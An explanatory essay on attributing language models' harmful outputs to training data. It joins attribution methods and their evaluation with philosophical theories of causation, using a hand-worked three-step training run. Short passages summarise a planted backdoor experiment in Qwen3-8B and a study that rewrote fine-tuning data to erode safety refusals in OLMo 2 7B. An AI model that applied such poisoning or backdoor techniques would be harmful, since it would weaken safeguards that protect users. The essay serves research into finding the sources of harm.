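# Attributing a model's harmful outputs to training data: how to individuate causes in gradual training

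## What it means to say that training data caused an output

Training data attribution means estimating how much particular training data contributed to a particular behaviour of a trained model. Researchers use it to find mislabelled examples, trace a stated fact to its source, value a data provider's contribution, and investigate harm. For example, they might look for the training data that led a chatbot to give dangerous advice or comply with a request it should have refused.

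Training consists of a long series of small numerical adjustments, each of which depends on the ones before, so there is no single event at which a model acquires a given answer. The result of an attribution therefore depends on what counts as a single cause, here called the causal unit. The causal unit could be a document, one appearance of that document at one moment of training, a group of documents, a whole phase of training, or a reply that the model generated during training.

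### How training works

A language model is a mathematical function with very many adjustable numbers, called parameters and written θ. The function takes some text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). To produce an answer, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again.

Training needs a measure of error, the loss. For a piece of text it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the tokens that actually came next, so a low loss means that the model found the text likely. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. A training program takes a handful of examples (a batch), computes the gradient for each, and shifts all the parameters a little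 in the direction that lowers the loss. One such shift is a step, and the learning rate, η, sets its size. In the notation of Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, with the simplest update rule, step *t* is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \sum_{i \in B_t} w_i \, \nabla \ell(z_i; \theta_t)$$

where $B_t$ is the batch, $z_i$ a training example, $\ell$ the loss and $w_i$ a weight. Ordinary training sets every weight to 1. Setting $w_i$ to 0 removes example *i*, and a value in between makes it count for less. Language models mostly use a more elaborate rule, Adam, which also keeps running averages of past gradients, so a batch can go on affecting the updates for some time after its own step.

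Developers usually train a model in stages, starting with pretraining on enormous quantities of general text. Supervised fine-tuning follows, using instructions paired with good responses. Preference training then uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as better, and raises the probability of the better one relative to the other. In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses, called rollouts, a scoring procedure rates them, and the updates make highly rated responses more likely.

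Each stage starts from the parameters that the previous one produced, which limits what an experiment on one stage can show. For instance, *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) studies harmful compliance in OLMo 2 7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters. To test an attribution, the researchers change some of the 378,341 pairs in the preference stage and repeat training from the checkpoint (a saved copy of the parameters) at the end of supervised fine-tuning. Pretraining's contribution is the same in the original and retrained models, so comparing them does not measure it.

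### Examples, occurrences and prompts

An example is an item in the dataset, and an occurrence is one appearance of that item at one step of one run. When training passes over the data more than once, each example has several occurrences, and their effects differ because the gradient in the formula above depends on $\theta_t$ as well as on $z_i$. The same text pushes the parameters in different directions at step 100 and at step 10,000. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, argues that attribution should attach to occurrences when the model's current state affects what data it trains on next, as in reinforcement learning. With a fixed dataset, attribution to either examples or occurrences makes sense.

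The prompt is also a cause of a harmful output, and a much more immediate one than the training data. An experiment in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separates the two causes. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model, on multiple-choice science questions and planted a backdoor. Some examples paired a trigger in a certain kind of context with a wrong answer, and others paired the same trigger in a different context with the right answer. The resulting model gave the planted answer to 80.9% of prompts that combined the trigger and the context. It was right about 94% of the time on prompts with only one of the two, so the trigger in the prompt made the difference between a wrong answer and a right one. But when the researchers removed the 10% of training examples that their best attribution method ranked highest and trained again, the planted answer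 appeared in only about 5% of cases, even with the trigger still in the prompt. The prompt explains why this model gave this answer on this occasion, while training data attribution uses the training data to explain only why the model responds to such prompts that way.

### Four choices that complete the question

Attribution methods often rank the same training data in incompatible orders. Li and colleagues think this is because many of the methods measure different things, whereas the usual explanation is that some approximate badly. They define influence only relative to a measured behaviour, a change to the training example, and a procedure for producing an alternative model from that change. Rege gives a similar list that adds the unit of attribution. Together, the lists imply that "which data caused this harmful output?" has an answer only once four things are specified: the causal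 unit, the change made to it, what stays constant, and how to measure the output.

Li and colleagues compared removing a training example with giving it extra weight, using a small image classifier with a unique optimum so that they could compute the effects exactly. The two changes produced different rankings of the examples, and approximation error cannot explain the difference.

A third possible change is to rewrite the example. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, used influence functions (formulas that estimate how the fitted model would change if one example counted slightly more or less) to pick the fine-tuning examples that should most support a behaviour. They then deleted those examples, doubled their weight, or replaced their responses, and did the same to random examples. In the tests of safety refusal in OLMo 2 7B, the unmodified model scored 0.841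 on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests where higher is safer. Deleting the selected examples lowered the score slightly less (to 0.825) than deleting random ones (to 0.806). Rewriting the selected examples to encourage compliance lowered it to 0.416, compared with 0.631 when random examples were rewritten.

Whether the selected examples caused the refusals depends on the test. Deleting them had no more effect than deleting other examples. Rewriting them had about twice the effect of rewriting random examples on this benchmark, but on a set of jailbreak prompts the selected and random rewrites did almost equal damage (0.334 and 0.346). Rewriting also puts new content into the data, so it shows how much the text at a given place in the dataset can affect the model, which is not quite the same as what the original text did. Luo and colleagues state that it does not test the influence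 estimate itself.

Two training runs on identical data produce different models if the initial parameters or the order of the data differ. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that most attribution methods therefore describe the training procedure, by predicting what would happen on average if someone trained a new model without the example. One can instead ask about a specific model by fixing the initial parameters, the order and every other random element, so that only the data vary. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) equates the expected effect of leaving one example out with the average treatment effect in statistics, which is what a drug trial estimates. This average is probably what someone needs when cleaning a dataset for the next model, while someone investigating an answer that a deployed model has already given probably needs the effect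 in that model's own training run. In reinforcement learning, one must also decide whether to keep the later rollouts as they were or have the altered model generate new ones.

The last choice is how to measure the behaviour. One can track the probability of one exact text, or have a judge (usually another language model) count how many generated answers show the behaviour. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) did both for one model's refusals of harmful prompts. The average probability of the phrase "I can't" was 63.1%, while a judge found refusals in 74.0% of generated continuations. The prompt sets differed in size, which may explain part of the gap.

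The choice of measurement can change which training examples appear responsible for an output. Li and colleagues built a training set in which some examples had wrong answers and others had explanations that did not fit, then tested how well several methods found each group, using the same model and data throughout. When the score tracked the answer token, the methods found the wrong answers well, with average precision between 0.64 and 0.94 (1 is perfect). When it tracked the loss on the explanation, average precision for the same wrong answers fell to between 0.11 and 0.13. The bad explanations showed the opposite pattern, with one method's average precision rising from 0.242 with an answer-based score to 0.596 with the explanation loss.

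A hypothetical case shows how different two reasonable questions can be. Suppose a chatbot tells a user with a fever to take three times the safe dose of a painkiller.

| | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Causal unit | One forum post | All posts from that forum |
| Change | Remove it | Rewrite them with correct doses |
| Held constant | The same run: same initial parameters, same order | Nothing but the procedure; average over fresh runs |
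| Measurement | Probability of that exact sentence | Share of answers to 200 dosage questions that a judge marks dangerous |

Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in an oddly worded sentence, and a single forum post is the only source of that wording. Removing the post from the training data would make the sentence much less likely, but the share of dangerous answers would not change, because hundreds of other posts give the same bad advice. These posts are redundant causes, meaning that if any one is removed, the others are enough to produce the effect. It is also possible that no single post has a measurable effect, while the forum as a whole accounts for most of the dangerous answers. One investigator could therefore blame the post and another the forum without disagreeing about any fact.

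### How researchers check an attribution

The most direct check is a retraining test. Researchers remove or alter the training data that a method ranks highest, train again and measure the behaviour, then do the same with an equal amount of randomly chosen data. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026), which deals with image generators, explains that removing any data changes a model somewhat, and the random deletion shows by how much. Li and colleagues ran one such test on an image classifier trained on data with deliberately wrong labels. They ranked the data with TracIn, which compares gradients at checkpoints saved during training. Removing the worst-ranked tenth raised accuracy by 3.20 percentage points with one measurement of the output and by 1.06 points with another, while random removal lowered it.

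A failed retraining test is harder to interpret than a successful one. The method may have picked the wrong examples, or it may have picked the right ones but the remaining data was enough to produce the behaviour anyway. The test also doesn't measure the effect of examples below the cut-off.

The linear datamodeling score covers the whole ranking. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) lays out the procedure. One draws many random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_M$ of the training data. For each subset the attribution method predicts the model's output by adding up the scores $\tau_i$ of the examples in it,

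$$g(S_j) = \sum_{i \in S_j} \tau_i ,$$

and the researchers train a model on that subset and record the actual output, $F(S_j)$. The score is the Spearman correlation between predictions and outcomes, which compares only their order: 1 means the same order, 0 no relation, −1 the reverse. One computes it for each test prompt and takes the mean.

Suppose an attribution method gives four documents A, B, C and D scores of 4, 2, 1 and 0 for a harmful answer. Adding the scores gives predictions of 6, 5, 3 and 1 for the subsets AB, AC, BC and CD. If models trained on those subsets give the harmful answer 30%, 34%, 12% and 5% of the time, the method has put AB and AC in the wrong order and ranked the others correctly, and the rank correlation is 0.8.

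Adding up the scores assumes that the effects of examples are additive, which is false when causes are redundant. The sum also makes the check sensitive to the scale of the scores. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* notes that one wildly wrong score can spoil the predictions for every subset that contains the example, whereas a test that removes the top-ranked examples requires less calibration.

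Estimating $F(S_j)$ also takes a lot of compute. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, define it as an average over training randomness, so each subset needs several runs, commonly five. Their reference collection for one small image classifier has 300 subsets with 40 runs each, or 12,000 trained models. They can reproduce the usual five-run score with a fifth to half as many runs, but nobody will train a large language model from scratch even that many times.

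Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) observe in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* that this averaging means the usual version of the score can't be used to evaluate an attribution for one specific checkpoint. Ilyas and Engstrom avoid this problem by fixing the randomness in the retrained models too. In tests that dropped random 1% subsets of an image classifier's training data, they report a correlation of 0.96 for their method and about 0.25 for earlier ones.

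### What access each question needs

How one can attribute an output to training data depends on what one has access to. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, distinguish three levels of access, all of which assume that the training data are available. With the training algorithm, one can leave data out, retrain and measure what the data contributed. With saved checkpoints and details such as the learning rates, but no way to repeat the run, one can trace an example's effect over the course of training. With only the final model, one can do neither, and Wei and colleagues conclude that one has to ask how sensitive the model is to an example instead of how much the example contributed.

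Wei and colleagues use further training as their standard for sensitivity. Starting from the final parameters, they train a little more on the full dataset and, separately, on the dataset without example *i*, then subtract the first result from the second and average over random data orders. The full-data run is necessary because most models have not fully converged and would change with more training anyway. Sensitivity can differ from contribution, since an example may have strongly influenced the model early in training yet make no visible difference to a short continuation at the end. They also show that several popular gradient-based methods, including influence functions, mathematically approximate further training, and argue that these methods are better suited to measuring sensitivity than contribution. The approximations were mediocre. The simplest methods did well on some tabular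 datasets at first but worse as the extra training continued, and agreement was much lower for image and text models.

Outsiders often lack access even to the final model. Zhang and colleagues tried attribution with a proxy, a substitute model that the outsider trains on the same data. Proxies from the same architecture family as the target gave usable scores even when their size differed. Proxies from a different family failed, even when the outsider could query the target and train the proxy to imitate its answers. For most commercial systems, therefore, only the developer can investigate the questions about contribution. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes OLMo as the only recent competitive model family whose makers release the post-training data, the training code and the intermediate checkpoints together, which is why two of the cases below use OLMo.

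## A three-step training run worked by hand

When a training run is small enough to work out by hand, we can repeat it, skip any step and calculate the outcome exactly. Approximation error therefore can't explain any disagreement between methods.

The model in this example has a single parameter, θ, which starts at 0. It trains on a single example whose target is 1, and the loss is ½(θ − 1)². The gradient is therefore θ − 1, and with a learning rate of 0.5 each step is

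$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - 0.5(\theta_t - 1) = 0.5\,\theta_t + 0.5$$

which moves θ halfway from its current value to 1. The program uses the example three times, so θ goes from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. The example could stand for a text that teaches a bad habit, with θ as the strength of the habit. Each step is one occurrence of the example, and the problem is to divide the final 0.875 among the three occurrences.

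### Four ways to divide the result

One method credits each step with the change it made at the time, which gives 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. TracIn assigns credit similarly for large models.

Another is to skip one step and run the other two. Each remaining step halves the distance to 1, so θ ends at 0.75 whichever step we skip, and each step is credited with 0.125. Unrolled differentiation, which follows a small change in an example's weight through the later steps, gives the same figures here.

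We can also keep all three steps but change the target from 1 to 0 at one of them, so that this step halves θ instead of moving it towards 1. If we change the target at step 1, θ goes 0, 0, 0.5, 0.75, and its final value is 0.125 lower than the original 0.875. If we change it at step 2, θ goes 0, 0.5, 0.25, 0.625, which is a drop of 0.25. If we change it at step 3, θ goes 0, 0.5, 0.75, 0.375, which is a drop of 0.5.

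Finally, one can apply an influence function at θ = 1, the value the run would approach if it continued. The gradient there is zero, and giving the example slightly more or less weight does not move the minimum of the loss. The example and each of its occurrences therefore have an influence of 0.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change made at the step | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
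| Drop in final θ if one skips the step | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Drop in final θ if one rewrites the target to 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| Influence function at θ = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All of these figures are correct, but they measure different things. The changes show when θ moved. Skipping a step shows how much lower θ would have ended if only the other steps had run. Rewriting the data at a step shows how much its content could alter the final value, which is what someone worried about tampering would want to know. The influence function shows how the optimum depends on the example's weight, but it can't distinguish one step from another because it describes only the end point.

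Crediting the changes puts step 1 first and step 3 last, while rewriting puts them in the opposite order. To see why, it helps to separate the size of a step's push from the fraction of the push that survives to the end. The pushes shrink (0.5, 0.25, 0.125) because θ gets closer to its target. The surviving fractions grow (¼, ½, 1) because every later step halves any difference in θ that exists when it begins. Crediting the changes counts the pushes and ignores what happens to them afterwards. Rewriting a target lowers the result of that step by exactly 0.5, whatever θ was at the time, so only the surviving fraction varies between steps. Skipping removes the actual push, so its effect is the push multiplied by the surviving fraction, and the two trends cancel. With a learning rate η between 0 and 1, the effect of skipping step *t* is

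$$\eta(1-\eta)^{t-1} \times (1-\eta)^{3-t} = \eta(1-\eta)^2$$

which doesn't depend on *t*. The exact tie is a peculiarity of using the same example with the same learning rate throughout. What carries over to larger models is that a big change early in training may mostly wash out, while a small one near the end has little time to do so.

### Making the unit larger

Suppose we treat the last two steps as a single cause. Skipping both leaves θ at 0.5, a drop of 0.375, but the separate drops from skipping step 2 and skipping step 3 add up to only 0.25. The totals differ because step 3 partly compensates when only step 2 is skipped. It starts further from the target and moves θ by 0.25 instead of 0.125, which makes up for half of the loss. Skipping both steps removes this compensation.

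Grouping also changes which cause looks most important. Skipping any single step has the same effect, but skipping the last two together has three times the effect of skipping step 1. One could equally well group the first two steps, which would then have three times the effect of step 3. If the unit is the whole example, removing it means skipping all three steps, so θ stays at 0. The example's leave-one-out effect is then the full 0.875, although its influence at θ = 1 is 0 and skipping any one of its occurrences has an effect of only 0.125.

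Rewriting has no such interaction. If $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ are the targets at the three steps, the final value is

$$\theta_3 = 0.125\,y_1 + 0.25\,y_2 + 0.5\,y_3$$

so rewriting the last two targets together costs 0.75, exactly the sum of rewriting them separately. Whether the steps behave as independent causes therefore depends on the change as well as on the steps.

### What makes one event distinct from another

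Philosophers have long argued about when two descriptions describe the same event. In the standard example, Brutus kills Caesar by stabbing him, and the stabbing and the killing could be one event or two. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Events* surveys the main theories, which are easy to try out on the three-step run.

Donald Davidson first proposed that events are identical if and only if they have exactly the same causes and effects. By this criterion, steps 2 and 3 are different events, because step 2 is a cause of step 3 but not of itself. Davidson later conceded that the criterion is circular, since causes and effects are also events, and we must be able to tell events apart before we can compare them. He then adopted the view that events are identical if they occur in the same place at the same time. This view separates the three steps, but it also separates the two halves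 of step 2 and allows a longer event consisting of steps 2 and 3, so it gives no reason to prefer one division of the run to another.

Jaegwon Kim's theory makes finer distinctions. He treats an event as an object having a property at a time, so two events are the same only if they share the object, the property and the time. At step 3, θ undergoes an update, and it also undergoes an update towards 1. These are different properties, so they can be different events on Kim's theory, although there is only one event if we distinguish events by place and time. This matters here because skipping step 3 removes the update, whereas rewriting it keeps an update and changes only its target, so the 0.125 and the 0.5 are effects of removing different things.

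Critics object that Kim counts too many events. If Sebastian takes a leisurely stroll, most people would say that the stroll and the leisurely stroll are one event. Kim preferred to say that they are different events, one of which includes the other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds this unconvincing because the two occupy exactly the same space and time. His fallback was to treat "leisurely" as a property of the stroll. Applied to the training run, this would mean that there is one update, which has the property of aiming at 1, and that rewriting tests how much that property matters. The arithmetic is the same either way, so an investigator can leave the dispute open as long as they describe clearly what the test changed.

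David Lewis built his theory of events around his account of causation, in which one event depends on another if the first would not have occurred without the second. He considered a man who says "hello" too loudly. The greeting causes a friend to greet him back, but the loudness doesn't, since a quiet greeting would have had the same result. Lewis concluded that these are two events, one more detailed than the other, but not distinct in the way a cause and its effect must be. He said the same of an event and its parts. So we can't list step 3 and the pair of steps 2 and 3 as separate causes and add their effects, because the pair already contains step 3.

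Lewis also warned against describing events in too much detail. Suppose a doctor keeps a patient alive until 4:12 who would otherwise have died at 4:08. If the exact time were essential to the death, the doctor would count as having caused it. Similarly, if the effect to explain is that θ ended at exactly 0.875, it depends on every step, since skipping any one gives 0.75. But suppose the model gives a harmful answer whenever θ is above 0.7, and the effect to explain is that answer. Skipping one step then makes no difference, while skipping any two prevents the answer because θ ends at 0.5. The steps have become redundant causes, although nothing about the run has changed. Rewriting one step can still prevent the answer, but only if it is step 2 or step 3.

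### Causes that are neither too large nor too small

Another idea is that a good cause should fit its effect. Stephen Yablo calls such a cause proportional. In his example, a pigeon named Sophie pecks at anything red. When she pecks at a scarlet target, it seems better to say that the red colour caused the pecking than that the scarlet did, because she would have pecked at other shades of red too. Yablo's *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations* makes this precise using screening off. One candidate cause, *x*, screens off another, *y*, if the effect would still have occurred had *x* happened without *y*. A proportional cause must screen off anything larger that contains it, and none of its own parts may screen it off.

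By this test, the whole run is too large to be the cause of the harmful answer at θ > 0.7, since any two steps would have been enough. A single step is too small, since it leaves θ at 0.5. Steps 1 and 2 together are about the right size, but so are the other two pairs. Yablo, however, counts less specific versions of an event as parts of it, along with its smaller pieces. Driving home, for example, is part of speeding home. "At least two steps happened" is a less specific version of "steps 1 and 2 happened", and it would have been enough for the answer even if the two steps had been different ones. It therefore screens off each particular pair. The proportional cause of the harmful answer is that the model trained on the example at least twice, and this cause doesn't include any particular step.

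This result is sensible for deciding how often a model may see a dangerous text, but less helpful for finding which occurrence was responsible. If a causal claim had to be proportional to be true, the claim that steps 1 and 2 caused the answer would be false. That requirement seems too strong, since skipping those two steps would have prevented the answer. Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober make a similar objection with a function that gives 6 for both 3 and 22. Setting the input to 3 caused the output of 6, even though 22 would have done the same. Likewise, skipping step 3 can cause θ to end at 0.75 even though skipping step 1 would have the same result.

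James Woodward accepts the objection and treats proportionality as a matter of degree. In *Proportionality* (The Brains Blog, 2021), he explains that a causal claim is false if it reports a dependence that doesn't exist, and less informative if it leaves out one that does. "The answer depended on whether step 3 took place" is false, given that the other two steps happened. "Steps 1 and 2 produced the answer" is true but omits that other pairs would have produced it too. Of the views considered here, Woodward's fits the numbers best, because it explains why the claim about "at least two steps" is better without denying that the particular steps had an effect.

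### Choosing what to vary

Woodward's larger theory, interventionism, identifies causes by what would happen if we changed them. It suits training data attribution well, since a retraining test is an intervention. But we have to choose the variables before we can intervene on them. In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* (2016), Laura Franklin-Hall argues that interventionism constrains this choice too little to explain why a more abstract explanation is sometimes better.

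Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, builds on a result by Peter Spirtes that two different sets of variables can describe the same causal system equally well, and extends it to linear models. The formula for $\theta_3$ above gives a simple illustration of the freedom involved. Instead of the targets at steps 2 and 3, one could use their sum, *s*, and their difference, *d* = $y_3 - y_2$. The formula becomes

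$$\theta_3 = 0.125\,y_1 + 0.375\,s + 0.125\,d$$

and predicts exactly the same results. One description has a variable for each step, and the other has a variable for what the last two steps have in common and another for how they differ. A researcher may prefer the first because it is easy to edit one target at a time, but that is a fact about what the researcher can conveniently do.

Even after we choose a variable, it may be unclear what intervening on it means. *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* discusses a study in which total cholesterol is unsuitable as a cause, because there are several ways to change the total and they may not have the same effect on health. "Removing the influence of step 3" has the same problem, since it could mean skipping the step or rewriting its target, and these give different results.

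Some philosophers conclude from conflicts like these that individual causes don't come in degrees. Carolina Sartorio compares two assassins whose bullets are each enough to kill with two whose bullets are both needed. A measure based on whether a bullet was necessary and one based on whether it was sufficient give different results, and she sees no general way to choose between them. Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg, in *Degrees of Token Causality*, reply that a measure doesn't have to be unique to be useful. A person with diabetes can learn from an episode of low blood sugar that exercise contributed more than breakfast, and act on that, even if experts would measure the contributions differently. But they agree with Sartorio that degrees of causation can't settle degrees of moral responsibility. Their defence supports using any row of the table above for a suitable purpose, such as deciding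 which step to guard against tampering, but not converting a row into shares of blame.

### Are training steps natural units?

Steps are arguably better units than the alternatives because, unlike a stroll, a training run has obvious dividing points. The program reads the current value of θ, computes the gradient, stores a new value and starts again, and θ never takes a value between 0.5 and 0.75. How θ reached 0.75 makes no difference to step 3, because the earlier steps affect it only through that stored number. (A program that uses Adam also stores its running averages, but the principle is the same.) Kaiser and Krickel, in *Individuation of Cross-Cutting Causal Systems in Cognitive Science and Behavioral Ecology*, describe natural boundaries, such as a cell membrane, as discontinuities that often act as selective barriers. The stored parameters between two steps come close to that description.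 They also make skipping a step an exact operation, unlike skipping the second third of a stroll.

Step 1 can be a cause of the final value even though its effect passes through θ at steps 2 and 3. It would be a mistake to extend the argument above to claim that only the last step caused the result because the stored value of 0.75 makes the earlier steps irrelevant. Yablo discusses a similar argument from Bertrand Russell, which implies that no cause could precede its effect, since some later intermediary would always screen it off. Yablo finds this conclusion absurd and therefore rejects the requirement that nothing later screen off a cause.

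The main reply to the argument for steps is that the developer chooses their number and size. With a learning rate of about 0.293, two steps move θ as far as one original step, so θ reaches 0.875 after six steps instead of three. Skipping one of the six lowers the final θ by only about 0.05. The developer could also put three copies of the example in one batch. With a learning rate of about 0.292, and the gradients added together as in the update rule given earlier, θ reaches 0.875 in a single step. Removing one copy then lowers the final θ by about 0.29, and there is no first or last occurrence to compare. All three runs start at 0, use only the one example and end at the same value, yet the effect of removing one occurrence varies almost sixfold. If steps were the natural units of learning, we would not expect their importance to depend so heavily on a setting that makes no difference to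 the final model.

Discreteness is also too common to single out steps. The multiplications that make up a gradient are discrete, as are the separate calculations for each example in a batch, and nobody proposes to explain a harmful answer by listing multiplications. Nor does having a clear boundary make something part of an explanation. Kaiser and Krickel give the example of the heart, which is a well-defined organ that memory would stop without, but which isn't part of the memory system. They argue that researchers individuate systems without natural boundaries by first identifying the phenomenon the system is responsible for and then finding the parts relevant to it.

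Their examples are cognitive systems and the niches of individual animals, but the approach also suits training. If the phenomenon is the harmful answer at θ > 0.7, the relevant factor in the original run is the number of times the model trained on the example. If it is the model's vulnerability to a late change in the data, the last step matters most. The step is still a real unit in that a developer can skip it and observe the result. This makes it a convenient place to intervene, but it may not explain much. Researchers can instead look for boundaries in what the model learns by measuring when its internal solution changes quickly. They would find none in this run, since θ covers half of the remaining distance at every step.

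## Several documents that teach the same harmful behaviour

The steps of the three-step run were redundant causes when the effect to explain was an answer that any two of them could produce. Separate documents can be redundant in the same way. Suppose three documents in a training set give the same dangerous advice, and a model repeats the advice after training on any two of them but not after training on only one. Publisher A wrote two of them, A1 and A2, and publisher B wrote the third, B1. Nothing else in the training data affects the behaviour.

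### Dividing the credit

Let *v*(*S*) be 1 if a model trained on the set of documents *S* gives the advice, and 0 if it doesn't. Then *v* is 0 for the empty set and for any single document, and 1 for any pair and for all three. The leave-one-out effect of A1 is

$$v(\{A1, A2, B1\}) - v(\{A2, B1\}) = 1 - 1 = 0$$

and the same holds for A2 and B1. The three effects add up to 0, although the documents together account for all of the behaviour.

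The Shapley value avoids this result. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a fair way for the members of a joint venture to divide the profits. We imagine adding the units one at a time, in every possible order, and credit each unit with the average change it makes when it arrives. For a set *N* of *n* units, the value of unit *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

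where the fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. For A1, the possible sets *S* are the empty set, {A2}, {B1} and {A2, B1}, and adding A1 to them changes *v* by 0, 1, 1 and 0. The sets {A2} and {B1} each have a weight of 1!·1!/3! = 1/6, so A1 has a value of 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3. By symmetry, so do the other two. These orders have nothing to do with the order of the documents in training, since every *v*(*S*) is the outcome of a complete training run on *S*.

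Now let the publishers be the units. A's documents are enough by themselves and B's is not, so *v*({A}) = 1, *v*({B}) = 0 and *v*({A, B}) = 1. Removing A lowers *v* by 1, and removing B lowers it by 0. With two units, every *S* has a weight of ½, and the Shapley values are

$$\phi_A = \tfrac12(1-0) + \tfrac12(1-0) = 1, \qquad \phi_B = \tfrac12(0-0) + \tfrac12(1-1) = 0$$

So B gets a third of the credit if we divide it among documents and none if we divide it among publishers. B1 makes a difference only when exactly one of A's documents is present, and we never consider that case if we treat A as a single unit.

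Ghorbani and Zou's *Data Shapley* (2019) applied the Shapley value to training data, with the trained model's performance as *v*. They allow a data source to be either one example or a set of examples, and reject leave-one-out because it violates their conditions for an equitable valuation. The usual argument for the Shapley value is that no other way of dividing credit satisfies a short list of axioms. For example, interchangeable units must receive equal credit, and a unit that never changes anything must receive none. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) links the method's popularity to this uniqueness, and says it is increasingly a standard tool for judging data quality in fields such as healthcare. However, the axioms apply only once the units have been chosen. Dividing the credit into thirds and giving it all to A both satisfy them, so they don't determine whether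 to count documents or publishers.

The calculation also requires a separate training run for each subset of the documents, so the number of runs grows from eight for three documents to more than a quadrillion for 50. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) therefore develops approximations, and a more recent method, In-Run Data Shapley, works within a single training run.

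### When one document is a copy of another

Credit that depends on the number of units can reward copying. In an example from *A Marketplace for Data* (2018), two sellers offer equivalent data and each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If seller A copies its data and sells both versions, A's total rises to 2/3 and seller B's falls to 1/3, although the model is no more accurate. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) reports the same effect in an experiment on classifying handwritten digits. One party supplied images of 0 and 8, and the other supplied images of 2 and 8 plus up to four copies of its dataset. As the number of copies grew, the copying party's combined value rose and the other party's fell.

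*Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) recommends alternatives such as the Banzhaf value, which gives every subset of the other units equal weight. In the marketplace example, each seller starts with 1/2. After A makes its copy, each of the three datasets has a value of 1/4, so A's total is still 1/2. But B's value has halved, and the credits no longer add up to 1.

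Developers often remove duplicates before training, which can change how much of a harmful behaviour is attributed to the documents that remain. If A2 is a copy of A1 and is removed, the model still gives the advice, but A1 and B1 are now both necessary. B1's leave-one-out effect rises from 0 to 1, and its Shapley value from 1/3 to 1/2, although neither B1 nor the model's behaviour has changed.

### Is a redundant document a cause?

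In the usual philosophical example of redundancy, two vandals throw rocks that hit a window at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. The throws overdetermine the shattering. Jonathan Schaffer's *Overdetermining Causes* (2003) defends individualism, the view that each throw is a cause. Collectivists hold that only the two throws together are a cause. A simple counterfactual test leads to collectivism because neither throw was necessary for the shattering. Schaffer says that J. L. Mackie and Lewis both found the intuitions unclear and chose collectivism for theoretical reasons.

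Schaffer argues that when two vandals each throw a rock and together break a window, each throw does everything we expect of a cause. Knowing about one rock is enough to predict and explain the broken window, and a court would not acquit a vandal because someone else threw a rock too. An unbroken physical process also connects each vandal's hand to the window. If neither throw did anything individually, it would be mysterious how the two together broke the glass.

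These arguments only partly carry over to the three documents. Either rock would have been enough, but A1 needs a second document, so we can't predict the advice just from knowing that A1 was in the training data. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) notes that writers often define overdetermination as having two or more distinct sets of causes, each sufficient for the effect. This definition fits our case better, since each of the three pairs is a sufficient set. The argument from processes carries over, because the training program computed a gradient from every document and changed the parameters accordingly. The argument about collective powers also carries over. An individualist should therefore say that all three documents are causes, including B1, and that publisher B contributed to the harm even though removing everything B wrote would change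 nothing.

A collectivist has to decide which collection is the cause. Removing any two documents stops the behaviour, so every pair passes the counterfactual test, including A1 and B1, which no single publisher controls. Formal definitions of causation give different results in a similar case, an election that a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0. *What caused what?* (2017) explains that earlier definitions by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl make each voter a cause of the victory. The newer definition in Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) makes every set of six voters a cause. By the same reasoning, the earlier definitions would make each document a cause, and the newer one each pair. The difference is smaller than it looks because, according to *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021), Halpern has suggested that "part of a cause" in the newer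 definition can stand for what people ordinarily mean by "cause".

Schaffer also suggests why collectivism can seem attractive. When nine riflemen shoot a prisoner, people tend to think of nine causes, but if they hear that a firing squad shot him, they tend to think of one. He attributes this to the conversational habit of keeping to the topic. Once the topic is the squad, mentioning a single rifleman seems irrelevant. Similarly, describing A1 and A2 as "Publisher A's documents" makes them seem like a more natural cause than A1 and B1, although the two pairs have the same effect on the model. There may still be good reasons to prefer the publisher as a unit. For example, a developer can decide to stop using A's material, or a careless editorial policy might explain both of A's documents.

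### Joint causation and preemption

If each rock adds force, the window breaks slightly differently with two rocks than with one, so one could argue that both throws were necessary for the exact shattering that occurred. They would then be joint causes rather than redundant ones. In *What Causally Insensitive Events Tell us About Overdetermination*, Sara Bernstein replies by adding an alarm that sounds when the window breaks. The alarm sounds the same for one rock as for two, so the throws overdetermine it. If the alarm grew louder with the force of the impact, the throws would jointly cause the loud sound. Bernstein distinguishes the two cases by whether the effect is sensitive to the extra cause.

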